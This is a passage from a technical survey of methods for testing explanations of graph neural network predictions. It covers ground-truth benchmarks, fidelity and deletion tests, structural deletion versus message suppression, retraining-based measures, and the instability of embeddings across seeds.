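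Nerini and colleagues call a set of ties $A$ an important subgraph if removing it lowers the probability of the predicted class to 0.5 or less, while removing only part of it doesn't. With $p_c$ for that probability and $E$ for all ties,

$$p_c(E\setminus A,v)\le 0.5,\qquad p_c(E\setminus B,v)>0.5\ \text{ for every } B\subsetneq A.$$

A tie is important if it belongs to at least one such set. Removing either Ben's tie or Cem's leaves one voter and one non-voter, which lowers the output to 0.5, so both ties are important. If Ana had a third voting contact, lowering the output to 0.5 would require removing two of the three voting ties. Any two would be enough, so all three would be important. This definition therefore includes redundant ties, which removing one tie at a time would miss.

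It also differs from GraphXAI's measure of accuracy. For the model that needs only one voting contact, Ben's and Cem's ties together form the single important subgraph. An explainer that returns only Ben's tie would get a full score on GraphXAI's measure but only half the recall here. The known answer depends on the question being asked. GraphXAI's valid explanations are enough to produce the label, whereas Nerini and colleagues look for ties whose loss could change the prediction.

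Their condition for a faithful explainer is that every important tie gets a larger score, in absolute value, than every unimportant one. Dia's tie is unimportant by this definition because removing it makes the prediction stronger. Integrated Gradients would give Ben and Cem about 0.23 each and Dia about −0.23. The signs are right and the scores add up to the change in output, but all three scores have the same size, so the method would violate the condition. The definition suits someone looking for the ties that support the prediction, but it is too narrow for finding every tie that affects it.

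With two layers, the important ties form paths. A contact's tie to Ana is important if the contact leans towards the predicted class after the first layer. A tie further out is important if it connects someone whose starting label is the predicted class to such a contact.

Nerini and colleagues tested five explainers on random networks of 1,000 nodes and on three citation networks. They gave 80% of the nodes in each network a label at the start. To create homophily in the random networks, they redirected a third of the ties from labelled nodes to others with the same label. None of the explainers identified the important ties every time. SubgraphX, the best method on GraphXAI's networks, did badly here, probably because it chooses nodes and then includes all ties among them. GNNExplainer kept improving with more rounds of optimisation, so the researchers gave it 10,000 instead of the usual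 100 to 300.

One of two recurring faults was that explainers often gave high scores to ties leading to one of the person's contacts, even though the contact's own tie to the person was unimportant. If Dia's message doesn't support the prediction about Ana, the ties that carry messages to Dia can't support it either. The repair starts at Ana and works backwards, lowering the scores of ties that feed into any tie scoring below a threshold. The threshold is 0 for methods with signed scores and 0.5 for masks between 0 and 1.

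This repair is quick and doesn't require running the model again. It is sound for a two-layer model, where a message from a contact of Dia's can reach Ana through Dia in only one way. In a deeper model, Dia's messages could also reach Ana through someone else, so a low score for Dia's tie to Ana would not rule out the ties behind it. Also, if the explainer's score for the last tie is wrongly low, the repair spreads the mistake to the ties behind it.

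The other fault is that some of the methods are numerically unstable. This could happen with a sigmoid function, for example, if voters outnumbered non-voters by 20 among Ana's contacts. The sigmoid's slope would then be about two billionths, too small to compare ties reliably. Nerini and colleagues address the instability by multiplying the model's weights by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted class. In this example, dividing the weights by 20 would raise the slope to about 0.2. The same fix could change a trained GNN's predictions, because a trained GNN can have constant terms that don't scale with the weights.

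The benchmark gives the most certain known answers, but only for a model that applies a simple majority rule. An explainer that fails on it is faulty, because we know exactly what the model computes. Passing is weaker evidence that an explainer will work on trained GNNs, which can combine messages in more complicated ways.

### Random networks without a motif

Some differences between networks don't come from any particular group of ties. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, trained GNNs to distinguish two kinds of artificial 300-node network. In one kind, ties form at random. In the other, nodes join one at a time and are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many ties, which produces a few very well-connected nodes.

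Each node had four features: its number of contacts, the average number of contacts its contacts have, the share of its contacts who are tied to each other, and its core number. The core number is the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a group whose members all have at least $k$ ties within the group. The researchers expected the number of contacts to matter most, because its distribution is the standard difference between the two kinds of network.

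All models reached 100% accuracy, but GNNExplainer often ranked a node's core number and its contacts' average number of contacts at least as high as the node's own number of contacts. The ranking also changed with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the internal representations and the random seed. The results were similar for randomised versions of four real networks, including one of US airports and one of trust between users of encryption software.

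The test scores features instead of ties, and its expected answer is open to dispute. If every newcomer makes three ties, the growth rule gives essentially every node a core number of 3. A random network with the same number of ties has a mix of higher and lower core numbers. A model could therefore distinguish the two kinds of network using only core numbers, and an explainer that ranked this feature first would be right about that model. As with the house, a fact that distinguishes the classes need not be the one the model uses.

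The changes between seeds are harder to dismiss, but Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov point out that training may have produced a model that relies on different features, or that GNNExplainer may have found a different solution for a similar model. The explainer would be at fault only in the second case.

### Co-authors and film genres as known answers

Real networks have no planted reasons for a prediction. Some tests don't need a known answer. The test in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), for example, counts how many of the highest-scored ties must be removed before the prediction changes. Other tests use outside information to decide which ties should matter. Kang and colleagues did this to test ExplaiNE, their method for explaining predicted ties in an embedding.

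One of Kang and colleagues' tests uses a network of researchers, where two people have a tie if they wrote a paper together. Suppose Ana and Eva have written exactly one paper together, with Ben as the third author. Ben may have introduced them, so the test counts Ana's tie to Ben as the right explanation for her tie to Eva. ExplaiNE ranks all of Ana's co-authors except Eva as possible explanations, without data on who wrote which paper. On papers with three, four and five authors, it ranked the right co-authors far higher than a random ranking did.

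Random choice is a weak baseline in this test. The paper's co-authors are all tied to one another, so each right answer is a contact of both Ana and Eva. A rule that picks their shared contacts would find all of them. If Eva has written no other paper, her only contacts are her co-authors on this one, and the rule would make no mistakes. The test shows that ExplaiNE recovers sensible local structure, but not that it does better than counting shared contacts, which requires no embedding.

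It also explains ties that are already in the network, whereas ExplaiNE is meant to explain predicted ones. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that two researchers won't always have met through an introduction. Even when they did, the introduction doesn't explain how the embedding came to place them close together.

The other test uses 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. A tie connects a user to a film, and a predicted tie is a recommendation. From each user's rated films, ExplaiNE selects the five that best explain the top recommendation. Neither the embedding nor ExplaiNE is given genres, so Kang and colleagues use them as an independent check. Films that explain a recommendation well should have genres similar to those of the recommended film.

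The similarity measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags two films share divided by the number of distinct tags they have between them. One user's top recommendation was *Batman*, tagged as action, adventure, crime and drama. *Batman Forever*, one of the five explanations, shares three of these tags and adds comedy, so it scores 3/5. *Supercop*, tagged as action and thriller, scores 1/5. The average over all five films is about 0.31.

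To see whether such a value is unusual, Kang and colleagues drew 50 random sets of five films that the same user had watched. They calculated how often a random set matched the recommended film's genres at least as well as ExplaiNE's set did. If the explanations had nothing to do with genre, these proportions would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across users. The actual proportions differed from an even spread by far more than chance could explain.

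This is good evidence of a connection with genre, but again the only comparison is with random choice. Ties in this network run only between users and films, so a user and a film can't share contacts. The equivalent simple rule would pick the films that share the most viewers with the recommended one. People who watch *Batman* probably watch other action films too, so this rule might also do well. Genre similarity also tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

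### Communities as known answers for embedding dimensions

DINE, a method by Piaggesi and colleagues, rewrites an embedding so that each dimension corresponds to a part of the network. They first tested it on a planted structure of 80 nodes in eight groups, with ties between all members of a group. Most of the eight dimensions of a DeepWalk embedding didn't match one particular group until DINE converted them.

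For real networks, they ran the Louvain algorithm, which finds groups with many ties inside and few between them. Each tie gets a label from the groups at its two ends, so ties between two particular groups form a category of their own. Piaggesi and colleagues then take the ties with positive edge utility on a dimension and compare them with each category. The score is the F1, which combines precision and recall:

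$$F1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

If a dimension has 100 ties with positive utility, 60 of which fall into a category of 80 ties, the precision is 0.6, the recall is 0.75 and the F1 is 0.67. Each dimension gets the F1 of the category it matches best. The final score averages these F1s, starting with the highest and stopping once the dimensions cover 90% of all ties, so it leaves out some of the worst matches.

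On Citeseer, a citation network with 2,110 papers and 3,668 ties, DINE raised the average F1 of DeepWalk's embeddings from 0.433 to 0.641. It also raised the average F1 on the other four networks, by 0.16 to 0.21. When Piaggesi and colleagues started from the embeddings of a GNN-based method instead, DINE improved the match on four networks and slightly worsened it on the fifth.

The comparison favours DINE because its orthogonality loss trains the dimensions to highlight separate groups of people, and the test scores them against separate groups. DeepWalk has no such objective. DINE doesn't see the Louvain groups during training, so the improvement isn't guaranteed, but part of it comes from training for something close to what the test measures.

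SPINE, which also converts existing embeddings, is a fairer comparison. It aims for vectors in which most values are zero and has no loss that separates groups. In a comparison with different settings, DeepWalk reached 0.491 on Citeseer, SPINE reached 0.543 and DINE again reached 0.641. DINE also scored higher on a network of web pages, but SPINE scored higher on the other three networks, by 0.003 to 0.046. Converting the embedding clearly helps, but the evidence that DINE does it better than SPINE is mixed.

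The Louvain groups also come from the same ties as the embedding. A match shows that a dimension follows dense parts of the network, but an analyst would need separate records to call such a part a school or a village. The F1 doesn't involve predictions about people either, so a dimension could match a community perfectly and still have no effect on a classifier's prediction of how its members vote.

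## Testing scores by removing ties

When there is no planted motif to compare tie scores with, researchers usually test the scores on the model itself. They remove the ties that the explainer ranks highest, run the model again and measure how much its output changes. If the scores are faithful, removing these ties should change the output more than removing the same number at random.

### The deletion test and its counterpart

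Let $E_i$ be the ties in person $i$'s computation graph and $S_i$ the ties that the explainer ranks highest. Write $p_i(\cdot)$ for the probability that the model gives to its original prediction when it has only the ties in brackets. The deletion test averages the fall in this probability over $N$ people:

$$\text{Fid}^+=\frac1N\sum_i\big[p_i(E_i)-p_i(E_i\setminus S_i)\big].$$

Its counterpart keeps the top ties and removes all the others:

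$$\text{Fid}^-=\frac1N\sum_i\big[p_i(E_i)-p_i(S_i)\big].$$

The names stand for fidelity plus and fidelity minus. A high Fid⁺ means that the model needs the selected ties, and a low Fid⁻ means that these ties are enough on their own. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other, as in the model that outputs 1 if at least one of Ana's contacts has a 1:

| Selected ties | Output without them | Fid⁺ | Output with only them | Fid⁻ |
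|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben and Cem | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GNNExplainer looks for small sufficient sets such as Ben's tie alone, so it can do its job perfectly and still fail the deletion test.

*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) combines the two measures into a characterization score, which is high only if the selected ties are both necessary and sufficient:

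$$\frac{2\times\text{Fid}^+\times(1-\text{Fid}^-)}{\text{Fid}^++(1-\text{Fid}^-)}.$$

The score is 0 for Ben's tie alone and 1 for Ben's and Cem's together. The score doesn't account for how many ties the explainer selected. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) points out that an explanation that includes the whole network gets the best possible result on both measures. So a comparison between explainers is fair only if they select the same number of ties.

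A fall in the output also means little by itself, because some models react to the loss of any tie. The random baseline corrects for this. It draws $R$ random sets $S^{(r)}$ of the same size as $S$ and subtracts their average effect:

$$\text{lift}=\text{Fid}^+(S)-\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^R\text{Fid}^+\big(S^{(r)}\big).$$

Ana has three possible pairs of ties. Removing her ties to Ben and Cem together lowers the output by 1, and removing either of the other pairs doesn't change it. Removing a random pair therefore lowers the output by 1/3 on average, and the best pair has a lift of 2/3.

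### Two meanings of "removing a tie"

In the example above, the model adds up messages, so removing a tie has only one sensible result. Suppose instead that Ana's output is the mean of her three contacts' features, 0.67. A program can remove Ben's tie from the network and average over the two remaining contacts, which gives 0.50. It can also replace Ben's message with 0 and still divide by three, which gives 0.33. Di Mauro and colleagues call the first operation structural deletion and the second message suppression.

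| Tie removed | Structural deletion | Message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Cem | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Dia | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Removing Dia's tie raises the output to 1 under structural deletion, the largest effect of the three ties, but changes nothing under message suppression.

Both results are correct, but they are for different questions. A researcher who suspects that Dia's tie was recorded by mistake needs structural deletion, which shows what the model would predict if the data didn't contain the tie. A researcher who wants to know what Dia's features contributed, given that the tie exists, needs message suppression. With a model that works from node embeddings, only the first question makes sense, and answering it requires refitting.

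Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give the same output if every layer of the GNN meets two conditions. Adding a message of 0 must not change the combined total, and the coefficient on one tie must not depend on which other ties exist. Each layer then computes the same numbers for everyone under either operation, so the next layer starts from identical numbers, and so on up to the output.

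GIN's plain sum meets both conditions. A plain mean fails the first because a message of 0 still counts in the denominator. GCN and attention-based models fail the second. In a GCN, deleting Ana's tie to Ben gives each of them one fewer contact, which changes the coefficients on all their other ties.

For layers that sum their messages, the difference has a simple form. Let $U$ be the set of removed ties, $c_{uv}$ the original coefficients and $c'_{uv}$ the recomputed ones. In the first layer, the totals for person $v$ under structural deletion and message suppression differ by

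$$\Delta_v=\sum_{(u,v)\notin U}\big(c'_{uv}-c_{uv}\big)\,\psi(h_u).$$

The sum includes only the remaining ties. The mean of Ana's contacts fits this form if each contact has a coefficient of 1/3. Deleting Ben's tie raises Cem's and Dia's coefficients to 1/2. Dia's message is 0, so the difference of 1/6 between 0.50 and 0.33 comes from Cem alone.

Di Mauro and colleagues tested how large the gap can get by trying every possible set of removals on a small network, using untrained models with random parameters. The largest difference in the raw output was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. For GraphSAGE, another common GNN, it was 0 when the model added up its messages and 0.410 when it averaged them.

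The proof assumes that removing a tie does not change anyone's features. This limits the proof's use for social networks, where a model may use a person's number of contacts as a feature. If a program recomputed that number after removing a tie, the two operations could differ even in GIN.

### How the choice affects a comparison of rankings

The same choice between structural deletion and message suppression applies to explainers that change ties while computing their scores. Integrated Gradients, for example, raises a gate on every tie from 0 to 1. The scores reflect structural deletion if the gate acts before the model computes its coefficients, and message suppression if it acts on the finished message. Di Mauro and colleagues ranked ties by both kinds of score for the same trained models and tested each ranking with both kinds of removal.

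The study used nine datasets: four of artificial networks with planted structures, four of molecules, and one of social networks, Reddit-Binary. It tested three architectures, GIN, GCN and GATv2, in 22 combinations of dataset and architecture. For each combination, 40 models were trained, with ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and predictions were explained for up to 50 test networks per model.

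They removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the ties and computed the area under the resulting curve:

$$F_{OP}=\int_0^{0.5}\big[\Phi(\text{all ties})-\Phi(\text{top share } q \text{ removed})\big]\,dq.$$

$\Phi$ is the model's output for the class it originally predicted. The first index shows how the ranking was built and the second how the test removes ties, with $S$ for structural deletion and $M$ for message suppression. Two differences compare the rankings under each kind of test:

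$$C_S=F_{SS}-F_{MS},\qquad C_M=F_{MM}-F_{SM},\qquad D=C_S+C_M.$$

If $C_S$ and $C_M$ are both positive, each ranking does better than the other on the test that matches it. If $D$ is positive, the structural ranking does relatively better on the structural test, but one ranking may still do better on both tests.

As the theory predicts, the two kinds of removal agreed in all nine GIN combinations, where the raw outputs differed by at most about 0.00001. Two other combinations were excluded because their models had learned almost nothing, which left eight with GCN and three with GATv2. $D$ was positive in 10 of these 11 combinations, for all ten seeds in each. In nine of the 11, each ranking did better than the other on its own test. On Reddit-Binary with GCN, for instance, $C_S$ was 0.57 and $C_M$ was 0.68.

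Both exceptions used GCN on artificial datasets. In one, the label depends on the distance between two planted houses, and the message-based ranking did better on both tests. In the other, the model has to distinguish houses from cycles, and the average $D$ was −0.26 (95% interval −0.56 to 0.06). $D$ was positive with two layers and negative with three or more.

A deletion test therefore partly measures whether it removes ties in the same way as the explainer. A researcher who designs both an explainer and its test could easily get a favourable result without noticing why.

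The choice of output also matters, because the raw values for the classes, called logits, can change when the probabilities don't. Suppose the logits for voting and not voting are 3 and 1, which makes the probability of voting 0.88. If a removal lowers both logits by 1, the logit for voting falls by a third, but the probability stays at 0.88. $D$ was positive in ten of the 11 combinations on both the logit and the probability, but the exception differed. It was the dataset of houses and cycles on the logit, and another artificial dataset on the probability.

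A program can also remove one direction of a tie or both. Removing only the arrow from Ben to Ana leaves Ana's messages to Ben in place, so in a deeper model information still travels along the tie. When Di Mauro and colleagues added the scores of both directions and removed them together, $D$ was positive and each ranking did best on its own test in all 11 combinations. For most social questions, removing both directions is the natural choice, because a tie between classmates goes both ways.

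They repeated the comparison with GNNExplainer. In the version in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, GNNExplainer's gates act on the finished messages, so running it and then deleting ties from the network mixes message suppression with structural deletion. With the same GNNExplainer ranking, the two tests gave clearly different areas in 7 of the 11 combinations. Message suppression gave the larger area in 5 of those and structural deletion in 2, so no fixed correction would convert one result into the other.

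When they built GNNExplainer rankings in both ways, each kind did better than the other on its own test in only four combinations. This result is less reliable than the one for Integrated Gradients, because restarting GNNExplainer on the same network often produced rankings that correlated only weakly with each other. In a separate pilot, the rankings had not reliably settled even after 1,600 rounds of optimisation.

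All nine datasets involve classifying whole networks, so the counts may not carry over to predictions about one person. Because the three GATv2 combinations use only molecules, their results can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. Di Mauro and colleagues made the logit their main output and added datasets after discarding an earlier run, so they don't present the study as a clean preregistered test. They consider neither kind of removal correct in general. A large area shows that the output is sensitive to a particular removal, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is better or that the tie has an effect outside the model.

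### Networks unlike the training data

Removing ties can also produce a network unlike any in the training data. Most residents in the Dutch register network have dozens of ties. If a test keeps only a resident's top five, the model has to make a prediction for a kind of person who was rare in training. The output may then change because the input is unusual, not because important ties were removed. Message suppression has a similar problem, because a GCN never trains on coefficients for 60 contacts together with messages from only five.

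*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) showed how badly this can distort a test. It compared explainers with three artificial rankings. One put the known important ties first, one put them last, and one was random. On a dataset of images converted to networks, the ranking with the important ties last got by far the best fidelity. On the dataset of houses and cycles, the random ranking scored best.

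Their method, GInX-Eval, trains the model further on the reduced networks. For each share $t$ from 10% to 90%, it removes the top ties from all training and test networks, fine-tunes the model on the reduced training networks and measures its accuracy on the reduced test networks:

$$\text{GInX}(t)=1-\text{test accuracy after removing the top share } t.$$

A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers whose first removals do the most damage:

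$$\text{EdgeRank}=\sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\dots,0.8}(1-t)\big[\text{GInX}(t+0.1)-\text{GInX}(t)\big].$$

A 0.3 fall in accuracy adds 0.3 to the score if it happens in the first 10% of removals, but only 0.06 if it happens between 80% and 90%.

Amara and colleagues tested fine-tuning on an artificial dataset with planted houses and grids, and it worked as intended. After fine-tuning, accuracy stayed level when they removed unimportant ties first, whereas it had fallen without fine-tuning. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the planted ties from the fine-tuned model's input.

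Removing random ties did more damage than removing the ties chosen by Integrated Gradients, PGExplainer or single-tie removal, and about as much as removing those chosen by GNNExplainer. But on every dataset except one, removing random ties also did about as much damage as removing the ties known to be important. An explainer's failure to beat random choice is therefore weak evidence against it.

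Fine-tuning also means that the test measures how well the model can refit without the removed ties, rather than how much the trained model relied on them. A model that relied on Ben's tie could switch to Cem's during fine-tuning, and GInX-Eval would then count Ben's tie as unimportant. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated ties can hide a fall in accuracy in this way.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem, information leakage, in an earlier retraining method for images. The pattern of removals can itself reveal the label. If an explainer removed mostly ties to older people for voters and mostly ties to younger people for non-voters, a retrained model could predict who voted from the ages of the remaining contacts. Its accuracy would stay high even if the removed ties had been essential to the original model. GInX-Eval also trains on networks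 from which an explainer has removed ties, so it can have the same problem.

#### Removing a few ties at a time

Robust Fidelity, the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, leaves the model as it is and makes smaller changes to the network. It removes each selected tie with a small probability $\alpha$ and averages over many draws:

$$\text{Fid}^+_\alpha=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbb E\big[p_i(E_i)-p_i(E_i\setminus S_i^\alpha)\big],$$

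where $S_i^\alpha$ is the random part of $S_i$ that the test removes. With $\alpha=1$, this is the ordinary deletion test. The experiments used $\alpha=0.1$ and 50 draws. The counterpart keeps all the selected ties and, in these experiments, each of the other ties with a probability of 0.9.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method by damaging planted motifs, leaving out some of the right ties and adding wrong ones. A good measure should fall steadily as the damage increases, which would give a rank correlation of −1. For a GCN on a tree-shaped network with planted cycles, the correlation was 0.23 for ordinary Fid⁺ and −0.99 for the robust version. The robust version also reached −0.99 or better in six of the other seven cases.

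In the remaining case, a GIN on a tree with planted grids, both versions had a correlation of +1 and so ranked the explanations exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, the planted ties may also be the wrong standard for judging explanations of this model.

Redundancy is harder to detect when few ties are removed at a time. In the model that needs only one voting contact, the output falls only if Ben's and Cem's ties are both removed. With $\alpha=0.1$, this happens in 1% of draws, so the average fall is 0.01. If the prediction depended on a single tie, the average fall from removing it would be 0.1. The robust version therefore gives a redundant pair a tenth of the score of a single essential tie, while the ordinary test gives both a fall of 1.

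#### Preparing the model for missing ties

F-Fidelity combines small removals with fine-tuning. It first trains the model further on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a share $\beta$ of the whole. These removals don't depend on any explainer, which prevents the leakage described above, and one fine-tuned model is enough to test every explainer. The test itself then never removes more than the model has learned to handle. Written for ties, with $|E|$ for the total number and $|S|$ for the number selected, the share of selected ties to remove is

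$$\alpha^+=\min\!\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta|E|}{|S|}\right).$$

If a person has 60 ties and $\beta=0.1$, the test removes at most six. If the explainer selected 20 ties, $\alpha=0.5$ would remove ten of them, so $\alpha^+$ falls to 0.3, which removes six.

Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on images, time series and text, but not on social networks. They added increasing amounts of noise to an explainer's scores, which gave them versions whose correct order they knew. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures did. The fine-tuned model may work differently from the original, however, and testing only the fine-tuned model can't reveal this. Researchers would at least have to check that both models make the same predictions on complete networks and react similarly to the removal of a few ties.

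Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, train new GNNs to focus on the nodes that an explainer picked out and then test them on networks of a different kind, such as heavier molecules. An explainer's score is the percentage by which its guidance improves performance over an ordinary GNN. They designed the score because high fidelity doesn't guarantee that an explanation reflects how the data came about. The score can't replace a test of faithfulness, because if a model relies on a pattern that holds only in its training data, a faithful explanation will reveal that pattern and get a low score.

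### Measures that are not interchangeable

Even without fine-tuning, there are many ways to test whether a set of ties is sufficient, such as deleting all other ties, deleting a random selection of them, or replacing the rest of the network with part of another one. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove that, for some models and networks, the same explanation's scores on two such tests can differ by as much as the scale allows.

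An experiment on artificial networks applied two sufficiency tests to three GNNs that select their own explanations. The first test replaced the unselected part with that of another network or removed ties at random. The second only removed a fixed number of the unselected ties. One model scored 81 and another 78 on the first test, but they scored 82 and 84 on the second. This reversal is weak evidence that scores from the two tests can't be compared, because scores also varied by one to three points between runs. The third model's score rose from 65 to 73, which shows this more clearly.

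A more basic flaw of the deletion test is that it doesn't penalize explanations for including irrelevant ties. Suppose a one-layer GNN makes a prediction about Ana, so only her three ties can affect it. One explainer selects these three ties, and another selects the same three plus a thousand ties between people she doesn't know. Deleting either set leaves Ana with no contacts, so both get the same Fid⁺. Robust Fidelity doesn't solve this, because it removes each of Ana's ties with the same probability no matter how many irrelevant ties the explanation includes.

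Azzolin and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of ties from the explanation, based on the average size of the networks in the dataset. If only one tie in an explanation is relevant, deleting one at random removes it half the time when the explanation has two ties, but only 1 time in 20 when it has 20, so adding irrelevant ties lowers the score. In their experiment, the score fell from 54 to 34 when the explanation grew from the top 30% to the top 90% of the network, while the corresponding Robust Fidelity score rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

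They also show that perfect faithfulness is not always a useful goal. Some GNNs are injective, meaning that any difference in a person's surroundings leads to a different result. Every tie within such a model's reach affects the output at least a little, so a perfectly faithful explanation must include all of them. An explanation short enough to read must leave out ties with small effects, and a test has to set the limit below which an effect can be ignored.

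### Explanations that pass without explaining

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations that are unrelated to how a model reaches its prediction. The paper looks at self-explainable GNNs, in which an extractor selects a small part of the network and a classifier makes the prediction from that part alone. The selected part serves as the explanation.

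In their main example, every network contains many red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The model must decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The green and violet nodes are the same in every network, so they carry no information about the answer. But the extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier then only has to check which node it received. The model predicts perfectly, but its explanations never include a red or blue node.

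Such an explanation can pass both fidelity tests and so appear both sufficient and necessary. Suppose the network has more red nodes than blue and the explanation is the green node. When only the green node is kept, blue is still not in the majority, so the extractor selects green again and the prediction stays the same. When the green node is removed, the classifier no longer receives the signal it needs, so the prediction changes.

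Azzolin and colleagues proved that several well-known self-explainable GNNs can reach the best possible accuracy with unfaithful explanations of this kind. They deliberately trained models to produce such explanations on four datasets, mostly without losing accuracy, and found that similar explanations can also arise in ordinary training. They used the deliberately trained models to measure how often an auditor would reject explanations known to be unfaithful.

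| Dataset | Fid⁺ | Fid⁻ | Swapping the rest of the network | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 15–27% | 12–32% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
| Images as networks | 38–58% | 65–93% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 4–5% | 21–70% | 99% | 94–97% |
| Sentences as networks | 9–44% | 8–51% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

The ranges cover three types of model. With the deletion test, an auditor would have accepted about 95% of the unfaithful explanations for molecules. Swapping the rest of the network worked almost perfectly on two datasets and hardly at all on the other two. EST, the new measure Azzolin and colleagues propose, tests sufficiency with all the kinds of change that earlier measures use separately. It was the most reliable of the four measures, but it still missed around half of the unfaithful explanations on two datasets.

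An explainer that scores ties after the model is trained can't pass the label along in this way, because the model makes its predictions without the explainer's scores. But researchers test these explainers with the same measures, and the results show that a good value on one measure doesn't establish faithfulness by itself.

### Gradient scores against random ties

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a deletion test with a random baseline to eight models on eight datasets. The models classify individual nodes rather than whole networks, which makes the task closer to predicting Ana's vote. For each test node, Guo and colleagues scored the ties within two steps by their gradients and selected the top 10%. They then computed the characterization score for these ties and subtracted the score for an equal number of random ties.

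The average lift in characterization score, on a 100-point scale, was 31.3 for GFT, 27.2 for GraphSAGE and 24.3 for GIT. GFT and GIT are foundation models, which learn from a collection of networks before users adapt them to a particular one. The other five models each had an average lift of 14 or less. The GCN's lift on one citation network was 5.4, with a standard deviation of 5.7 across five runs, so its gradient scores may have been no better than random there. Guo and colleagues conclude that only a few methods produce gradient scores that consistently beat random ties.

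Lift may be low because the gradients fail to identify the ties that the model uses, or because the model hardly uses ties at all. If Ana's own features almost determine the prediction, removing any 10% of the ties barely changes it, and no ranking can do much better than chance. Removing all the ties would help distinguish these cases. If the output barely changes, we can learn little about the explainer from the test. The benchmark also covers only gradient scores, so another explainer might do better on the same models.

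### What to report

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend specifying, for every deletion test, the kind of removal, the output, the class the test follows and whether the test removes one or both directions of a tie. If the research question doesn't determine the kind of removal, they recommend testing both. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows that describing the removal takes only a sentence or two. For one model, it states that the remaining neighbours' weights are rescaled after a removal. For another, whose output is a plain sum, it removes the terms directly and explains that no rescaling is necessary.

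A report should also state how many ties were removed, since larger explanations tend to have larger effects, and whether the model was fine-tuned. For explainers with random starting values, it should give the spread over several restarts, because a single run may not be typical.

A test should also specify which ties its random baseline draws from. In a two-layer model, Ana's computation graph may contain 5,000 ties, only 60 of them her own. Her own ties usually matter more than those between her contacts and people she doesn't know, so an explainer that picked six of her ties blindly would probably beat six random ties from the whole graph. To show that the scores distinguish among her own ties, the test must draw the random ties from those 60.

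A complete report on an imaginary Ana with 60 ties might read as follows. The researchers removed her six highest-scored ties in both directions, recomputed all coefficients and left the model's parameters unchanged. The probability of the originally predicted class fell from 0.81 to 0.62. When they removed six of her ties at random, in 1,000 separate draws, it fell by 0.05 on average and by more than 0.15 in 2% of draws. With message suppression, it fell by 0.08 for the top six ties and by 0.04 for random ties.

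## Repeating the analysis with other seeds, embeddings and network data

A tie score can pass a deletion test on one trained model and still change when someone retrains the model. A setting called the seed determines the random numbers that training uses for the starting values, the sampled walks and the order of updates. With a different seed, the same method gives different vectors for the same network. The new vectors may predict votes just as accurately but lead to different scores for Ana's ties.

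### Rotation

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding places two people at the same point, (1, 0), so their dot product is 1. If we rotate the whole embedding by 45 degrees, both people move to about (0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is still 1, but their edge utilities change, because edge utility compares the product on one dimension with the products on the others.

| Turn | Position of both people | Dot product | Utility, dimension 1 | Utility, dimension 2 |
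|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The same holds for any number of dimensions. If $z_u$ and $z_v$ are row vectors and $Q$ is a rotation matrix, then $QQ^\top=I$ and

$$(z_uQ)(z_vQ)^\top=z_uQQ^\top z_v^\top=z_uz_v^\top.$$

Training only on dot products therefore doesn't favor any one orientation of the embedding, so the orientation depends on the seed. Dimension 7 in one run may be unrelated to dimension 7 in the next.

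The problem affects scores that refer to a single dimension. It doesn't show up in accuracy, because a logistic regression computes its prediction from $\beta\cdot z$, which stays the same if the weights $\beta$ rotate with the vectors. Scores that measure a change in the output, such as those from refitting without a tie or from ExplaiNE, also stay the same under a rotation.

DINE removes much of this freedom through its limits on the values and its orthogonality loss. Suppose one dimension is 1 for the members of a school, another is 1 for the residents of a village, and everyone else has a 0 on both. Rotating these two dimensions by 45 degrees would give one of the groups a negative value, which DINE doesn't allow. The numbering of the dimensions is still arbitrary, because swapping two of them changes none of the three losses. If a network has no such clearly separated groups, several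 sets of dimensions may fit about equally well.

Piaggesi and colleagues trained each model five times. The average match between DINE's dimensions and the communities in a network hardly changed between runs, with standard deviations of 0.010 to 0.027 for DeepWalk vectors. They didn't report whether the same tie got the same utility in every run. On a citation network with 44,324 ties, their measure of how many ties belong to a dimension varied a great deal. It averaged 0.684, which corresponds to about 1,500 ties, but a value one standard deviation higher corresponds to about 20,000.

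### What changes between runs of an embedding method

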